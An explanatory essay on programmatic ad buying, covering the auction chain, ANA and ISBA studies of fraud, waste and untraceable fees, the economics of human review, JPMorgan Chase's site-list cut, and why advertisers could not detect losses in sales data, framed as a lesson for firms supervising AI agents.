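# Why advertisers tolerated fraud, waste and opacity in automated ad buying, and whether firms will do the same with AI agents

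## How automated ad buying works and what advertisers were losing

Programmatic advertising is the buying and selling of advertising space through software instead of negotiated orders. An advertiser sets a budget and describes the people it wants to reach, and the software then buys individual impressions. An impression is one showing of one ad on a web page, in an app or on a connected television. Jounce Media, a research firm, estimates that advertisers spent about $88 billion this way in 2022, or about 11 percent of global spending on media advertising. That figure excludes search ads and the closed systems of companies such as Meta and TikTok.

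Programmatic ad buying spread from about 2010, and for much of the time since, advertisers have known that part of their money went to bots, worthless pages and fees that nobody could trace, but they kept spending. Firms have now begun to hand other work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The advertisers' behavior is relevant to these firms because people seldom check each step of an agent's work either.

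### From page load to payment

Suppose someone opens a news article on a phone. The page has an empty slot near the top, which the publisher wants to fill with an ad before the text finishes loading. The *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), the trade body of large US advertisers, maps what happens next. The publisher's software first tries to filter out visits from bots. It then passes the slot to a selling platform (also called a supply-side platform, or SSP), which is software that offers publishers' space to bidders. The selling platform runs its own bot filter and sends out a bid request, a short message describing the page, the slot, the device and anything known about the visitor.

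Bid requests go to buying platforms, also called demand-side platforms or DSPs, which bid on behalf of advertisers. A buying platform filters for bots again, checks the slot against each advertiser's instructions and calculates a bid wherever they match. An advertiser can also pay a verification firm, which checks ads for bots and visibility, to rule out suspect slots before bidding. The highest bid wins. Under the older rule, the winner paid roughly the runner-up's bid. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) notes that Google had moved its display auctions to a rule under which winners pay what they bid. This automated auction for a single impression, called real-time bidding, runs while the page loads.

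The advertiser's ad server then delivers the picture or video. If the publisher accepts the verification firm's code, the code records whether the ad appeared on the visible part of the screen, and the firm checks again for bots. Buyers and sellers quote prices as CPM, the price of one thousand impressions. The average CPM in the ANA's matched data was $2.66, so the slot above the news article would have cost about a quarter of a cent.

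In practice, publishers offer the same slot through several selling platforms at once (between six and 18 for the busiest sites in the ANA's data), and selling platforms resell space to one another. As a result, an advertiser can end up bidding against itself.

The money moves through a chain of contracts. In the simplest version the advertiser pays its agency, the agency pays the buying platform, the buying platform pays the selling platform and the selling platform pays the publisher, with each keeping something on the way. ISBA (2020), the trade body of UK advertisers, had the accounting firm PwC follow the spending of 15 large advertisers, among them Unilever and Nestlé, to 12 well-known publishers. For the impressions that PwC could trace, the average split looked like this:

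| Who received the money | How they earn it | Share of advertiser's spend |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Fixed fee, commission, or one fee bundled with technology costs | 7% |
| Buying platform | Fee for bidding, usually a percentage of spend | 8% |
| Ad servers, verification firms, data sellers | Separate fees on the advertiser's side | 10% |
| Selling platform | A cut of about 14% of the publisher's revenue | 8% |
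| Other technology on the publisher's side | Fee on the publisher's revenue | 1% |
| Publisher | Keeps what remains | 51% |
| Unknown | PwC could not attribute it | 15% |

Advertisers usually receive a summary showing the number of impressions, their average price, the percentage that were viewable and the number of clicks. Records of each impression, known as log-level data, also exist, but different companies hold them in different formats, and an advertiser needs the right contracts to get them. When the ANA surveyed its members in the autumn of 2023, 41 percent said their company used log-level data.

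### What people stopped deciding

An advertiser who bought a page in a magazine chose the magazine, negotiated the price and could open the issue to look at the ad. In real-time bidding, software places ads on whatever pages the target audience visits, an auction sets a new price each time, and hardly anyone sees the ad in place. Advertisers can get a list of these websites as a standard report from their buying platform, yet in the ANA's survey only 46 percent of companies tracked even the number of sites on a typical campaign.

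Advertising fraud existed before automated buying. Gordon and colleagues point out that newspapers and other outlets inflated their circulation figures to raise ad prices, and that the industry responded by setting up an independent body to audit them.

People still set the budget, the audience and the targets, such as a ceiling on CPM or a minimum share of viewable ads. They can also give the software a list of permitted or forbidden websites. Some ads are bought through private deals, in which a seller offers space to selected buyers at a price agreed beforehand. These deals accounted for 41 percent of spending in the ANA's matched data. They were often unlike the old way of choosing a publication, because the private deals of the advertisers in the study covered 16,500 websites on average.

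Better software has not eliminated the remaining work either. DoubleVerify, a verification firm, surveyed 2,020 marketers in 25 countries and found that half used AI bidding from an outside supplier, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Respondents still spent about ten hours a week adjusting campaigns by hand, only 14 minutes less than the year before, as Rijo reported in *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (2026). People therefore remained involved in ad buying, but they managed the settings instead of individual purchases.

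### Fraud, waste and opacity

People tend to lump complaints about programmatic buying together as "fraud", which makes the figures hard to follow. Fraud is deception for money, such as disguising a machine as a person or passing off one website's ad space as another's to collect what the advertiser pays. For example, malware on a home computer can open web pages the owner never sees. Each page load sets off real auctions, real advertisers win them, and the money goes to whoever runs the pages. The industry counts such cases as invalid traffic, which also includes ordinary web crawlers, so an invalid impression is not always fraudulent. In the ANA's study, invalid traffic made up 0.78 percent of impressions after all the filtering, or just under $1 million of spending. However, most of the industry estimates that Gordon and colleagues collected put fraud at 10 to 30 percent of digital advertising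 revenue.

An ad can be wasted even when the viewer is real. A person loads the page and the ad appears, but it does little or nothing for the advertiser. The usual example is the made-for-advertising site, which is built to carry many cheap ads and offers readers little of value. The ANA names one, *Herald Weekly*, which it describes as AI-generated and which a hurried buyer might mistake for a respectable newspaper. These sites buy their visitors through clickbait ads elsewhere and fill the page with advertising. Their numbers look good because the ads load in view, few of the visitors are bots, and CPMs are 25 percent lower than on other sites.

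The ANA found no meaningful difference in invalid traffic between made-for-advertising sites and the rest. Katten's *ANA Study Finds Over $20 Billion in 'Efficiency Gains' Possible in Programmatic*, a law firm's commentary on the study, therefore goes too far in calling the money spent on these sites "evidence of fraud, pure and simple". "Worthless" may go too far as well, since some of the ads still get credit for sales. Jounce Media estimates that they are at least 50 percent less likely to do so than the internet average. Even at three quarters of the price, an advertiser pays at least 50 percent more for each of those sales.

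Opacity means nobody can tell where the money went, whether or not any was stolen. The 15 percent in the bottom row of the table is the best-known case. PwC compared the winning bid in the buying platform's records with the gross revenue in the selling platform's records, and the two often disagreed. Hidden fees, currency conversion, resale between platforms or poor data could explain the gap; PwC said it did not know. It matched only 31 million of 267 million impressions, or 12 percent. The tracing took a year and a half and cost about £1 million, against a budget of £300,000, according to the trade publication AdExchanger.

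When ISBA repeated the exercise, the untraceable share fell to 3 percent, according to *Programmatic Advertising’s “Unknown Delta” Drops to Three Percent in Second ISBA/PwC Study* (Cross-Kovoor, 2023). The trade publication MediaPost reported a match rate of 58 percent. In its own data, the ANA split its advertisers between two technology suppliers, and one supplier's records showed no gap while the other's showed a gap of 17 percent. Missing records therefore probably explain most of the missing money, but advertisers in 2020 had no way of knowing that, and they kept paying.

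### The ANA's 36 cents

The 2023 ANA study is the natural baseline because it tracked both where the money went and the quality of what it bought. Twenty-one advertisers volunteered their records for September 2022 to January 2023. Together they had spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions. Their campaigns averaged 44,000 websites and apps each, with a range of 3,627 to 222,534.

The headline figure comes from following $1,000 after it enters a buying platform. Fees for platforms and data take $290, which leaves $710 for the sellers of the space. Of that $710:

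- $95 buys impressions that did not meet the standard for visibility;
- $5 buys invalid traffic;
- $150 buys non-measurable impressions, for which no one can tell whether the ad could be seen;
- $100 buys space on made-for-advertising sites.

The remaining $360 is the study's 36 cents on the dollar "reaching the consumer". In its later benchmark, the ANA calls the impressions this money buys qualified, meaning that they are measurable, viewable, free of invalid traffic and not on a made-for-advertising site. Katten's commentary misreads the phrase to mean that at most 36 cents reaches the publisher. In fact, 71 cents reached sellers, and about half of that bought qualified impressions.

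The ANA notes in its summary that the study left out agency fees and brand safety (whether an ad ran beside content that embarrasses the advertiser), so the true share could be smaller. If American agencies took the 7 percent that PwC found in Britain, 36 cents would shrink to about 33. The standard for "viewable" is also low. Half of a display ad's pixels must be on screen for one second, or two seconds for video, so an ad can count as a qualified impression without anyone noticing it.

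Other choices may overstate the loss. The largest deduction, the $150, covers ads that nobody could measure, but an attentive viewer may still have watched an ad in a video player that doesn't run the measuring code. The ANA acknowledges that the value of non-measurable impressions and of made-for-advertising sites is subjective and leaves it to each advertiser to judge. If the non-measurable impressions count as good, the 36 cents becomes 51, and if the made-for-advertising sites count too, it becomes 61. Fees also differ from the other losses because they pay for a service, though perhaps an overpriced one. Still, even the most generous count leaves 39 cents of the dollar going to fees, bots and ads that failed the visibility test.

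These 21 advertisers were probably better organized than most. Sixty-seven ANA members had wanted to take part, but 46 never got past the legal and other hurdles to obtaining their own data. The ANA also expected the participants to have less invalid traffic than advertisers who take no precautions. This suggests that the ordinary advertiser did worse. Buying platforms also chose whether to take part. Three leading ones, The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo, stayed out, and it's hard to say in which direction their absence skews the result.

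The wide spread within the sample bothers me, though somewhat less because every advertiser spent some money on made-for-advertising sites.

But the share ranged from 0.13 percent to 42 percent of spending, so a different group of 21 advertisers could have produced a quite different average. The $123 million is also about 0.14 percent of the $88 billion market to which the ANA applied its findings.

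That step produced the other famous number, $22 billion of avoidable loss a year, which has two parts. About $10 billion comes from scaling up the sample's spending on made-for-advertising sites. The ANA took the $88 billion, subtracted $20.3 billion for connected television, which has no such sites, and multiplied the rest by 15 percent, the share its sample had spent on them. This assumes that the sample was typical and that all of that money was recoverable.

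The other $12 billion or so would come from better buying in general, such as shorter lists of websites and more direct contracts. For this part the ANA cites a model in which advertisers move about a quarter of their spending from the worst combinations of selling platform and publisher to the best ones, and get roughly 20 percent more for their money. The model assumes that good impressions cost the same after the money moves. That is reasonable for one advertiser but not for a whole market, because good publishers have limited space and advertisers would drive up the price if they all moved a quarter of their budgets there. The $22 billion is better read as a rough sum of what each advertiser could save if the others didn't change their buying than as an amount the industry could recover together.

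### Why did the spending go on?

Little of this was new in 2023. The World Federation of Advertisers had published a guide to programmatic costs in 2014. In 2016 the ANA warned advertisers against leaving their media spending entirely to agencies and urged them to appoint a chief media officer to oversee it. It repeated the advice almost unchanged in 2023. Advertisers tolerated the losses, meaning that they kept spending while knowing that they were losing a share of the money and that some remedy existed.

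Losses were public from at least 2016, so why did advertisers keep spending without having people examine the websites and sellers they were buying from? Perhaps they accepted the losses rationally, because checking would have cost more than it saved and cheap impressions were worth buying even with the bad ones mixed in. Perhaps the people who bought the ads had bad incentives, because they benefited from low prices whether or not the ads worked. Advertisers may also have been unaware of the problem, since only about 46 percent of the media professionals in the ANA's survey had heard of made-for-advertising sites before June 2023. Or perhaps the problem was already being solved. The ANA (2026) put the qualifying share at 45.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026, although the ANA (2025) had still counted $26.8 billion in yearly losses the summer before.

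## What it would have cost to bring human review back

The simplest reason for not checking is that a check can cost more than it saves. Having a person look at an item pays only if

(chance the item is bad) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (money saved by catching it) > cost of looking

Reviewing an ordinary invoice usually saves much more than it costs. If one invoice in a hundred is wrong, a clerk catches four out of five of the wrong ones, and each mistake costs $2,000, then checking an invoice saves $16 on average. Five minutes of the clerk's time at $20 an hour costs $1.67. Reviewing a single ad impression would cost far more than it saved.

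### Checking one impression

In the second quarter of 2026, the better-performing half of the advertisers in the ANA's benchmark paid an average CPM of $7.90, or $0.0079 per impression. Suppose that 30 percent of impressions are bad, the reviewer catches them all, and the advertiser always gets its money back. Each check then saves an average of 0.3 × $0.0079, or about $0.0024. If a check takes ten seconds, a reviewer who earns $20 an hour costs about $0.056 per check, about 23 times what it saves.

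Thirty percent is a round but realistic figure. Those advertisers paid $11.94 for every thousand qualified impressions, so about a third of what they spent went on impressions that didn't qualify. The worse-performing half paid $6.55 per thousand impressions and lost 52.5 percent of it in the same way. A ten-second check of each impression would still have cost them 16 times what it saved.

It's hard to find realistic assumptions under which human review would break even. If 30 percent of impressions were bad, the reviewer would have to judge each one in less than half a second, or the CPM would have to rise to about $185. Using software to pick out suspicious impressions for review wouldn't help. Even when an impression was certain to be bad, rejecting it would save less than a cent and reviewing it would cost more than five cents, so the advertiser would do better to refuse it unseen. A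 reviewer who looked only for bots would save almost nothing, because the ANA put invalid traffic at 0.1 percent of spending.

The formula leaves out harm beyond the price of the ad, such as the embarrassment of appearing next to a violent video. To justify the ten seconds of human review, that harm would have to average about 5.3 cents per impression, or one $53,000 embarrassment in every million impressions. The average advertiser in the ANA's 2023 study bought about 1.7 billion impressions in five months. At that rate, it would have suffered $90 million of damage on a budget of about $5.9 million, so it would have done better not to advertise.

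### Volume and speed

The 21 advertisers in that study bought 35.5 billion impressions. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would have taken 98.6 million hours, or a year's work for about 49,000 people. Wages would have come to about $2 billion, to check $123 million of spending. To keep up with the ads as they ran, the advertisers would have needed nearly 120,000 full-time reviewers for the five months of the study.

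Impressions have become more expensive since then. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) covers 20.9 billion impressions from the first quarter of the year, which cost $160 million. Reviewing them the same way would have cost about $1.2 billion, or seven times the ad spending instead of 16 times.

In any case, a human reviewer would have been too slow to stop a purchase. Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering*, a technical guide for companies that bid in its auctions, gives a typical bid deadline of 80 to 1,000 milliseconds, including network time. Google sends fewer requests to bidders that often miss it. A person can therefore examine an impression only after the ad has run, when the advertiser has to ask for a refund. Some sellers do compensate buyers. PubMatic's *Form 10-K*, the annual report of a large selling platform, describes a program that credits buyers for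 fraudulent ad space. The program would presumably not cover an ad that a real person saw on a worthless page.

The number of offers is even larger, because a buying platform evaluates far more impressions than it buys. The Trade Desk's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) report 20 million ad opportunities every second, or about 1.7 trillion a day. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take 600 million people working eight hours every day.

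That figure may count the same ad slot more than once. Duplicate offers of a slot are common enough that the industry's technical standards body has drafted voluntary guidance against them (Rijo, 2026, *IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide*). Companies also use terms such as "impression" loosely. PubMatic's chief executive writes of more than one trillion impressions a day (Goel, 2026, *The AI Revolution Is Increasing the Strategic Value of Scaled Advertising Platforms*), while PubMatic's annual report gives hundreds of billions of impressions and a trillion bids. Even if nine in ten of The Trade Desk's opportunities were duplicates, reviewing the rest would still take 60 million people.

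### Checking a website or a seller

Nobody could have reviewed impressions one by one, but human review may still have been affordable, because a person who opens a website learns something about every ad that will run there until the site changes. A person who checks a company that sells space on many sites likewise learns something about every ad sold through it.

The table estimates the labor cost of several kinds of review for the average advertiser in the ANA's 2023 study, based on $20 an hour and guesses about how long each review takes.

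| What someone looks at | How many | Time for each | Labor cost | Share of ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every impression | 1.7 billion | 10 seconds | $94 million | 1,600% |
| Every website and app | 44,000 | 2 minutes | $29,000 | 0.5% |
| The busiest websites only | 3,000 | 2 minutes | $2,000 | 0.03% |
| A short list of sellers | 100 | 1 working day | $16,000 | 0.3% |
| A random sample of impressions | 1,000 | 5 minutes | $1,700 | 0.03% |

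For websites, the formula gives the opposite answer. The average advertiser spent about $133 on each site, and two minutes of a reviewer's time cost 67 cents. Sites made for advertising received 15 percent of spending. If a given site has the same 15 percent chance of being one of them, a perfect check keeps an average of about $20 away from such sites, which is 30 times the cost of the check.

Sites varied widely around that average, however. The ANA found that 3,000 websites supplied 86 percent of the impressions in its study. If a typical advertiser's spending followed the same pattern, its other 41,000 sites averaged only about $20 each, and many must have received a few cents. At the odds above, it's worth opening any site that gets more than about $4.50. An advertiser could drop the rest unopened and probably lose little. The ANA's partners analyzed part of the data and found that sites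 outside the top 3,000 had twice the rate of invalid traffic of the top 500, and their ads were 12 percent less viewable.

The $20 figure also overstates the value of site review, because an ad on a made-for-advertising site is rarely a total loss. If such an ad produces half as many sales as an ad elsewhere for three quarters of the price, as Jounce Media's estimate implies, then moving the money elsewhere recovers about a third of it. The average advertiser spent about $880,000 on these sites, so it would gain about $290,000. One review of all 44,000 sites would still pay for itself ten times over. Repeating the full review every month at $50 an hour would cost about $370,000 over the five months, which is more than the advertiser would gain. The ANA recommends updating lists of permitted sites monthly, but a reviewer who did this would need to open only the new sites and those that had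 changed.

Advertisers can also share the work of reviewing websites, since they would all reach much the same verdict on a given site. For its study, the ANA used a list from Deepsee.io, a firm that identifies made-for-advertising sites, rather than classifying sites by hand.

A reviewer looking at a page would learn little about bots and nothing about hidden fees, so the second term in the formula, how much a reviewer would catch, is close to zero for those losses. Site review targets a different and larger loss, the money spent on made-for-advertising sites. In the ANA's breakdown of the advertising dollar, these sites took 20 times as much as invalid traffic.

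People are not especially good at choosing sites either. Mela, Roos and Sousa (2023) studied advertisers that buy space directly from publishers and ad networks at fixed prices. The median advertiser expected 0.177 percent of impressions on a new site to produce a click, about four times the true median of 0.045 percent, and advertisers spent considerable sums on sites they later abandoned. But a site reviewer mainly has to notice when a page consists mostly of ads, which is easier than predicting how many people will click.

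Checking sellers takes fewer decisions. The ANA suggests that 75 to 100 trusted sellers would give an advertiser access to thousands of good websites, and advises using only five to seven selling platforms, compared with the 54 used by the advertisers in its study. Some of this review already happened on the sellers' side. PubMatic lists manual review among its quality controls, alongside fraud-detection software and a selection process for publishers. It also sells space from partners that each bundle thousands of smaller sites and apps, so an advertiser that approves PubMatic also relies on those partners' checks.

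Google similarly used people to review the YouTube videos that brought in the most money and a general rule to deal with small channels. Fortune's *YouTube Has a New Tool in Its Quest to Please Advertisers* (2018) reports that the company promised to have people watch every second of the most popular videos that could carry ads. It also removed advertising from a large number of channels, 99 percent of which had earned less than $100 from ads in the previous year.

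### A sample of 1,000 impressions

An advertiser that only wants to know how much it is losing can examine a random sample of impressions. If an auditor checks 1,000 and finds that 300 are bad, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 27 and 33 percent. The margin is almost the same whether the campaign has ten million impressions or ten billion.

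Reviewing the sample would cost $56 at ten seconds per item. A careful check would take closer to five minutes, which would bring the cost to about $1,700.

The sample is much less useful for rare problems. At the 0.78 percent rate of invalid traffic in the 2023 study, it would contain about eight bad impressions, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6 percent. The auditor would also have to adjust for what each impression cost, because counting them equally would overstate the money lost to made-for-advertising sites, which made up 21 percent of impressions in that study but only 15 percent of spending.

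To draw a representative sample, the auditor first needs the log-level data for the whole campaign. These records contain the time, place, price and type of each ad, and the user who saw it, according to AdExchanger's *Advertisers, Here’s One Weird Trick From The ANA*. If some suppliers hold back their records, the sample covers only the suppliers that cooperated. In ISBA's first study, PwC could match 12 percent of impressions, and advertisers could have learned little about the other 88 percent from a random sample of those.

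The auditor also has to confirm that the ad ran on the site listed in the log. The New York Times did not sell video ads on the open exchanges, but resellers kept offering them under its name, according to Digiday's *Study*. In the test it covers, only one in 400 of the video impressions offered under the worst-affected publisher's name was authentic. An auditor who only opened the publisher's website would have approved all 400. The auditor would have to check the seller against the publisher's public list of authorized sellers, which takes a minute if the log includes the seller's name.

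Even then, the auditor would need a copy of the page as the visitor saw it, a measurement of whether the ad was on screen and some evidence that the visitor was a person, because it is hard to tell that from a record. To check the fees, the auditor would also need the prices that each company in the chain paid and received.

Obtaining the data is much harder than reviewing it. AdExchanger reports that some exchanges refuse to share log files because they consider them proprietary, and that some have contracts with publishers that forbid them to disclose prices. Most of the companies that wanted to join the ANA's study never obtained their data. The $1,700 for reviewing a sample is therefore the cheap part, and an advertiser without the right contracts might spend far more on lawyers to get the data.

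That excuse does not apply to websites, because the buying platform provides the list of sites as a standard report. Bill Duggan, an executive at the ANA, told AdExchanger that nobody needs log files to know that 44,000 websites are too many.

### The JPMorgan Chase review

JPMorgan Chase tried bringing back human review in March 2017. The New York Times had pointed out that an ad for the bank's private-client business was running on a website called Hillary 4 Prison, according to the trade publication Marketing Dive. In the same weeks, several large companies pulled their ads from YouTube after finding them next to extremist videos.

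The bank's ads were appearing on about 400,000 websites a month. According to the fullest account, from the marketing research service WARC, the bank went through its records for a 30-day period and found that only 12,000 of the sites, or 3 percent, had led to any activity beyond an impression. An employee then opened each of the 12,000 to see whether the bank wanted to advertise there. About 7,000 failed, which left 5,000.

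None of the accounts gives the time this took. At one minute per site, reviewing 12,000 sites would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, and cost $4,000 at $20 an hour. At three minutes per site, it would take 15 weeks and cost $12,000. Marketers in the DoubleVerify survey that Rijo reported spent about ten hours a week adjusting campaigns by hand, so 200 hours equals about 20 weeks of one marketer's adjustments. Opening all 400,000 sites for a minute each would have cost about $133,000, which a bank of that size could also have afforded.

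A person looked at only 12,000 of the 400,000 sites, after sorting the bank's records had eliminated the other 388,000. In IAB's *Going Clear! The Digital Ad Industry’s Supply Chain Revolution Just Happened*, the head of the online advertising industry's trade body exaggerated this into a "human-eyes review" of the 400,000 sites.

The first filter was crude. Business Insider describes the 12,000 sites that passed it as the ones that were generating clicks. At the true median click rate that Mela and colleagues found, which may differ for automated buying, a site needs about 2,200 impressions to produce one click. A good site that showed the bank's ad 500 times would have had a four in five chance of getting no clicks, so many of the 388,000 sites that failed probably did so because they were small. Filtering by clicks made sense as a way to save labor, for the reasons above, but failing the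 filter is no evidence that a site was bad. The human review is better evidence of quality. A person checked the 12,000 sites that had passed the filter and found that 7,000 of them were places where the bank did not want to be.

The bank saw little change in what it paid for impressions or in how visible its ads were. Its chief marketing officer, Kristin Lemkau, said, "It's only been a few days, but we haven't seen any deterioration on our ..."

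The bank's flat results are weak evidence that the other 395,000 sites were worthless, though people have often taken them as proof. They came from one company over a few days, with no comparable set of ads left running on the old list. The bank did not publish its figures or say which ones it was watching. If its impressions were as concentrated as those in the ANA's study, the 5,000 sites had already been carrying most of its ads, and removing the others moved only a small part of the money. Nobody could have detected the effect of that within a week, whether the small sites were useless or quite good. Eric Franchi, a co-founder of the ad technology firm Undertone, warned that firms like his could lose 95 percent of their volume from such cuts, but he missed that losing 95 percent of the websites does not mean losing 95 percent of the ads.

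The case shows that a very large advertiser could review sites quickly, with no obvious problems. I think that's enough to reject the idea that site review was impractical, though it doesn't show how much money the review saved.

Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March* reports that six months later the bank was advertising on about 10,000 sites, twice as many as after the first cut. The number rose by half in May, according to the tracking firm MediaRadar, but by August it was growing only 6 percent a month. An executive at a buying platform guessed that publishers had been asking the bank to let them back in. The increase could mean that the first cut had removed good sites, or simply that a list needs regular updating. The bank had not gone back to its old way of buying, since 10,000 was 2.5 percent of the original number.

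The bank then used the same combination of software and people on YouTube, where it had stopped spending for six months. Its staff built a program that applied 17 filters, such as the number of subscribers and the topics of the videos, and cut about 5 million channels to 3,000, according to Marketing Dive. After the program scored a channel, an employee checked it before the bank approved it. Digiday's *‘It’s certainly never going to end’* notes that not every company can invest the time and money this took. That is a fair objection to building software, but the earlier website review had needed only a standard report and someone to open the pages.

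### Few advertisers followed

The head of the IAB predicted that a wave of big brands would take similar action. At the start of 2017, the research firm Forrester had found that only 29 percent of marketers took an active part in choosing the websites on their lists. It's hard to see such a wave in the later figures. The average advertiser in ISBA's 2020 study used 40,524 websites, and the ANA's average three years later was slightly higher. The two studies covered different companies, so they don't establish a trend, but both averages are far above 5,000, and the ANA thinks a campaign could probably manage with fewer than that. The ANA's benchmark for early 2026 is still 32,998 websites and apps for the better-performing half of advertisers and 67,049 for the worse half.

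The potential savings were not always small either. Adalytics, a firm that investigates where ads appear, reports in *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads* that a single brand had spent more than $10 million on made-for-advertising sites. The money went through social media and direct purchases as well as automated buying, but a few weeks of a junior employee's time would have cost far less.

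It was reasonable that nobody reviewed individual impressions, because each involved very little money and there were so many of them. But that doesn't explain why so few advertisers had someone open the websites on their own lists or look into the companies selling to them. That work would have cost the average advertiser in the ANA's study less than 1 percent of its ad spending.

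## Why the losses did not show up in results

An advertiser can look for losses by checking whether its ads sell as much as they should. If a fifth of the impressions go to bots, the campaign should bring in about a fifth fewer extra sales. Few advertisers could have detected such a shortfall, because ads have only a small effect on what each person buys, while purchases vary a great deal for other reasons.

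### A small effect among erratic shoppers

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on digital ads. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a group that could see the ads or to a control group, so any difference between the groups' purchases came from the ads or from luck. Most experiments included more than 500,000 people.

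An advertiser wants to know the return on investment, which is the profit from the extra sales minus the cost of the ads, as a percentage of that cost. A return of −100 percent means the ads produced no extra sales, and a return of zero means they just covered their cost. Even with so many people, the median 95 percent confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser whose ads appeared to break even couldn't rule out that it had lost half its money or made a 50 percent profit.

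Gordon and colleagues write that even the narrowest interval exceeded 50 points. The standard errors in an earlier version of the paper, Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), imply that the narrowest was about 35 points. Ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to distinguish reliably between ads that had no effect and ads that broke even. Only three could distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even, and none could distinguish a 10 percent return from breaking even.

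The 2013 version works through a typical campaign, using median figures from the 19 experiments with retailers. The retailer spends $0.14 per person over about two weeks, which pays for a few dozen display ads. In that time the average person buys $7 worth of goods from the retailer, which keeps half of that as gross profit. To earn a 25 percent return, the ads must bring in $0.175 of gross profit per person, or $0.35 of extra sales.

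That is a 5 percent rise in sales, but it is hard to detect because purchases vary so much from person to person. The standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The figures would be roughly the same if ten people in every thousand spent $700 each and the rest spent nothing. The ads would then have to raise the number of buyers from 10 to 10.5 per thousand, and that number already varies by chance from one group of people to the next.

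Lewis and Rao calculate how clearly the effect should stand out from this variation:

t = √(N / 2) × (effect ÷ standard deviation)

Here N is the number of people in each of the two groups, and a t above 1.65 counts as evidence that the ads had an effect. With a million people in each group, the expected t is √500,000 × (0.35 ÷ 75), or 3.30, and the experiment detects the effect about 95 percent of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected t is 1.04, and the experiment misses a healthy campaign 74 percent of the time.

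### Losing a fifth to bots

Suppose that a fifth of the impressions go to bots and the effect falls by a fifth, from $0.35 to $0.28 per person. Gross profit falls to $0.14 per person, which is exactly what the ads cost, so the retailer no longer makes any profit from them. To notice the drop, the retailer has to detect a difference of $0.07 instead of $0.35. By the formula, detecting a difference one fifth the size takes 25 times as many people.

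The table applies the same calculation to other losses, always with a 95 percent chance of noticing.

| Share of the effect lost | Lost sales per person | People needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (do the ads work at all?) | $0.35 | 2 million |
| Half | $0.175 | 8 million |
| A fifth | $0.07 | 50 million |
| A tenth | $0.035 | 200 million |
| A twentieth | $0.0175 | 800 million |
| 0.78 percent | $0.0027 | 33 billion |

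The average advertiser in the ANA's 2023 study could have gained about a twentieth by moving its money off made-for-advertising sites. The last row uses that study's rate of invalid traffic. At that rate, the experiment would need four times as many people as there are on Earth.

Even these numbers are too favorable, because they assume the retailer knows that a clean campaign brings in exactly $0.35 per person. If it had to measure a clean campaign and a campaign with bots in separate experiments, the chance errors of both would add up. It would then need 200 million people, more than half the population of the United States, to notice the loss of a fifth. Lewis and Rao also assume that each additional ad a person sees has less effect than the one before, so losing a fifth of the ads reduces the resulting sales by less than a fifth. That makes the damage smaller and harder to detect.

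Measuring for longer doesn't help much either, because an ad's effect fades over the following weeks while purchases remain erratic. Lewis and Rao show that including another week makes the result less precise if that week's effect is less than about half the average effect of the previous weeks. A firm can learn more by pooling many campaigns, and they think some firms could learn their average return from repeated experiments of $500,000 each. But an advertiser that has always lost a fifth of its impressions has no period without that loss to compare with, so it would conclude that its ads break even.

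Most advertisers didn't run experiments. A common shortcut was to compare people who had seen an ad with people who had not. In 2008 the president of comScore, a large audience-data company, called this method "straightforward" in the *Harvard Business Review* and used it to report a 300 percent improvement. The comparison was misleading because advertisers aim their ads at people who are already likely to buy.

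Lewis and Rao describe an ad that costs half a cent and must persuade one person in 6,000 to break even. If the people who see it are already 10 percent likelier to buy than those who don't, they write, that existing difference is 600 times the effect of the ad. The figure is right only if they mean ten percentage points, which is a lot for what they call "a very modest degree of targeting". If the ad instead went to people with a 5.5 percent chance of buying rather than 5 percent, the existing difference would be 30 times the ad's effect. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't would then credit it with 31 times what it had achieved. If bots took a fifth of the impressions, the measured effect would fall from 31 to 30.8 times the break-even effect, a drop too small for anyone to notice.

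These results come from large, established companies, and Lewis and Rao warn that they may not hold for small firms or new products. A new company that gets most of its customers through ads would see sales drop if the ads stopped working. Very large losses are also easier to find, as the table suggests. Uber, for example, discovered that much of its app advertising did nothing.

### Counting the bots directly

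An advertiser could count bots instead of looking at sales, but it would need a way to identify them. A log records that a device loaded a page and clicked on an ad, but not why. A person's accidental tap and a click from a criminal's program can leave the same record. The Media Rating Council, which accredits audience measurement in the United States, therefore defines invalid traffic by its characteristics. Pixalate (2026), a company that sells fraud detection, quotes the council's warning that its use of the word "fraud" is "a custom definition strictly for advertising measurement purposes" and not the legal one.

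Any count also leaves out the bots that nobody caught. What a detector reports is

(share of bots × chance of catching a bot) + (share of people × chance of mistaking a person for a bot)

Suppose 20 percent of impressions come from bots. A detector that catches one bot in five and wrongly flags 1 percent of impressions from people will flag 4.8 percent of all impressions. If only 4 percent of impressions come from bots, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and has the same false-positive rate will also flag about 4.8 percent. To tell these situations apart, an advertiser would have to know what share of bots its detector misses, and it would need a better detector to find out.

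A stricter fraud detector wrongly flags more real visitors, and publishers lose the money they would have earned from them. Min Chen, who studies ad networks, says in George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* that anyone who tries to catch all the fraud will "mis-detect a lot of non-fraud".

People who build bots can design them to do well on whatever advertisers measure. A bot can easily keep an ad on the screen long enough to count as viewable, and it can click on the ad too. If a bot clicked on one ad in a hundred, its click rate would be 22 times the true median that Mela and colleagues found across websites. An advertiser that told its buying platform to look for clicks would then spend more on ads shown to the bot. Mass-produced AI pages can score well even without bots. TAG, an industry certification body, reports that they have high viewability and little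 invalid traffic.

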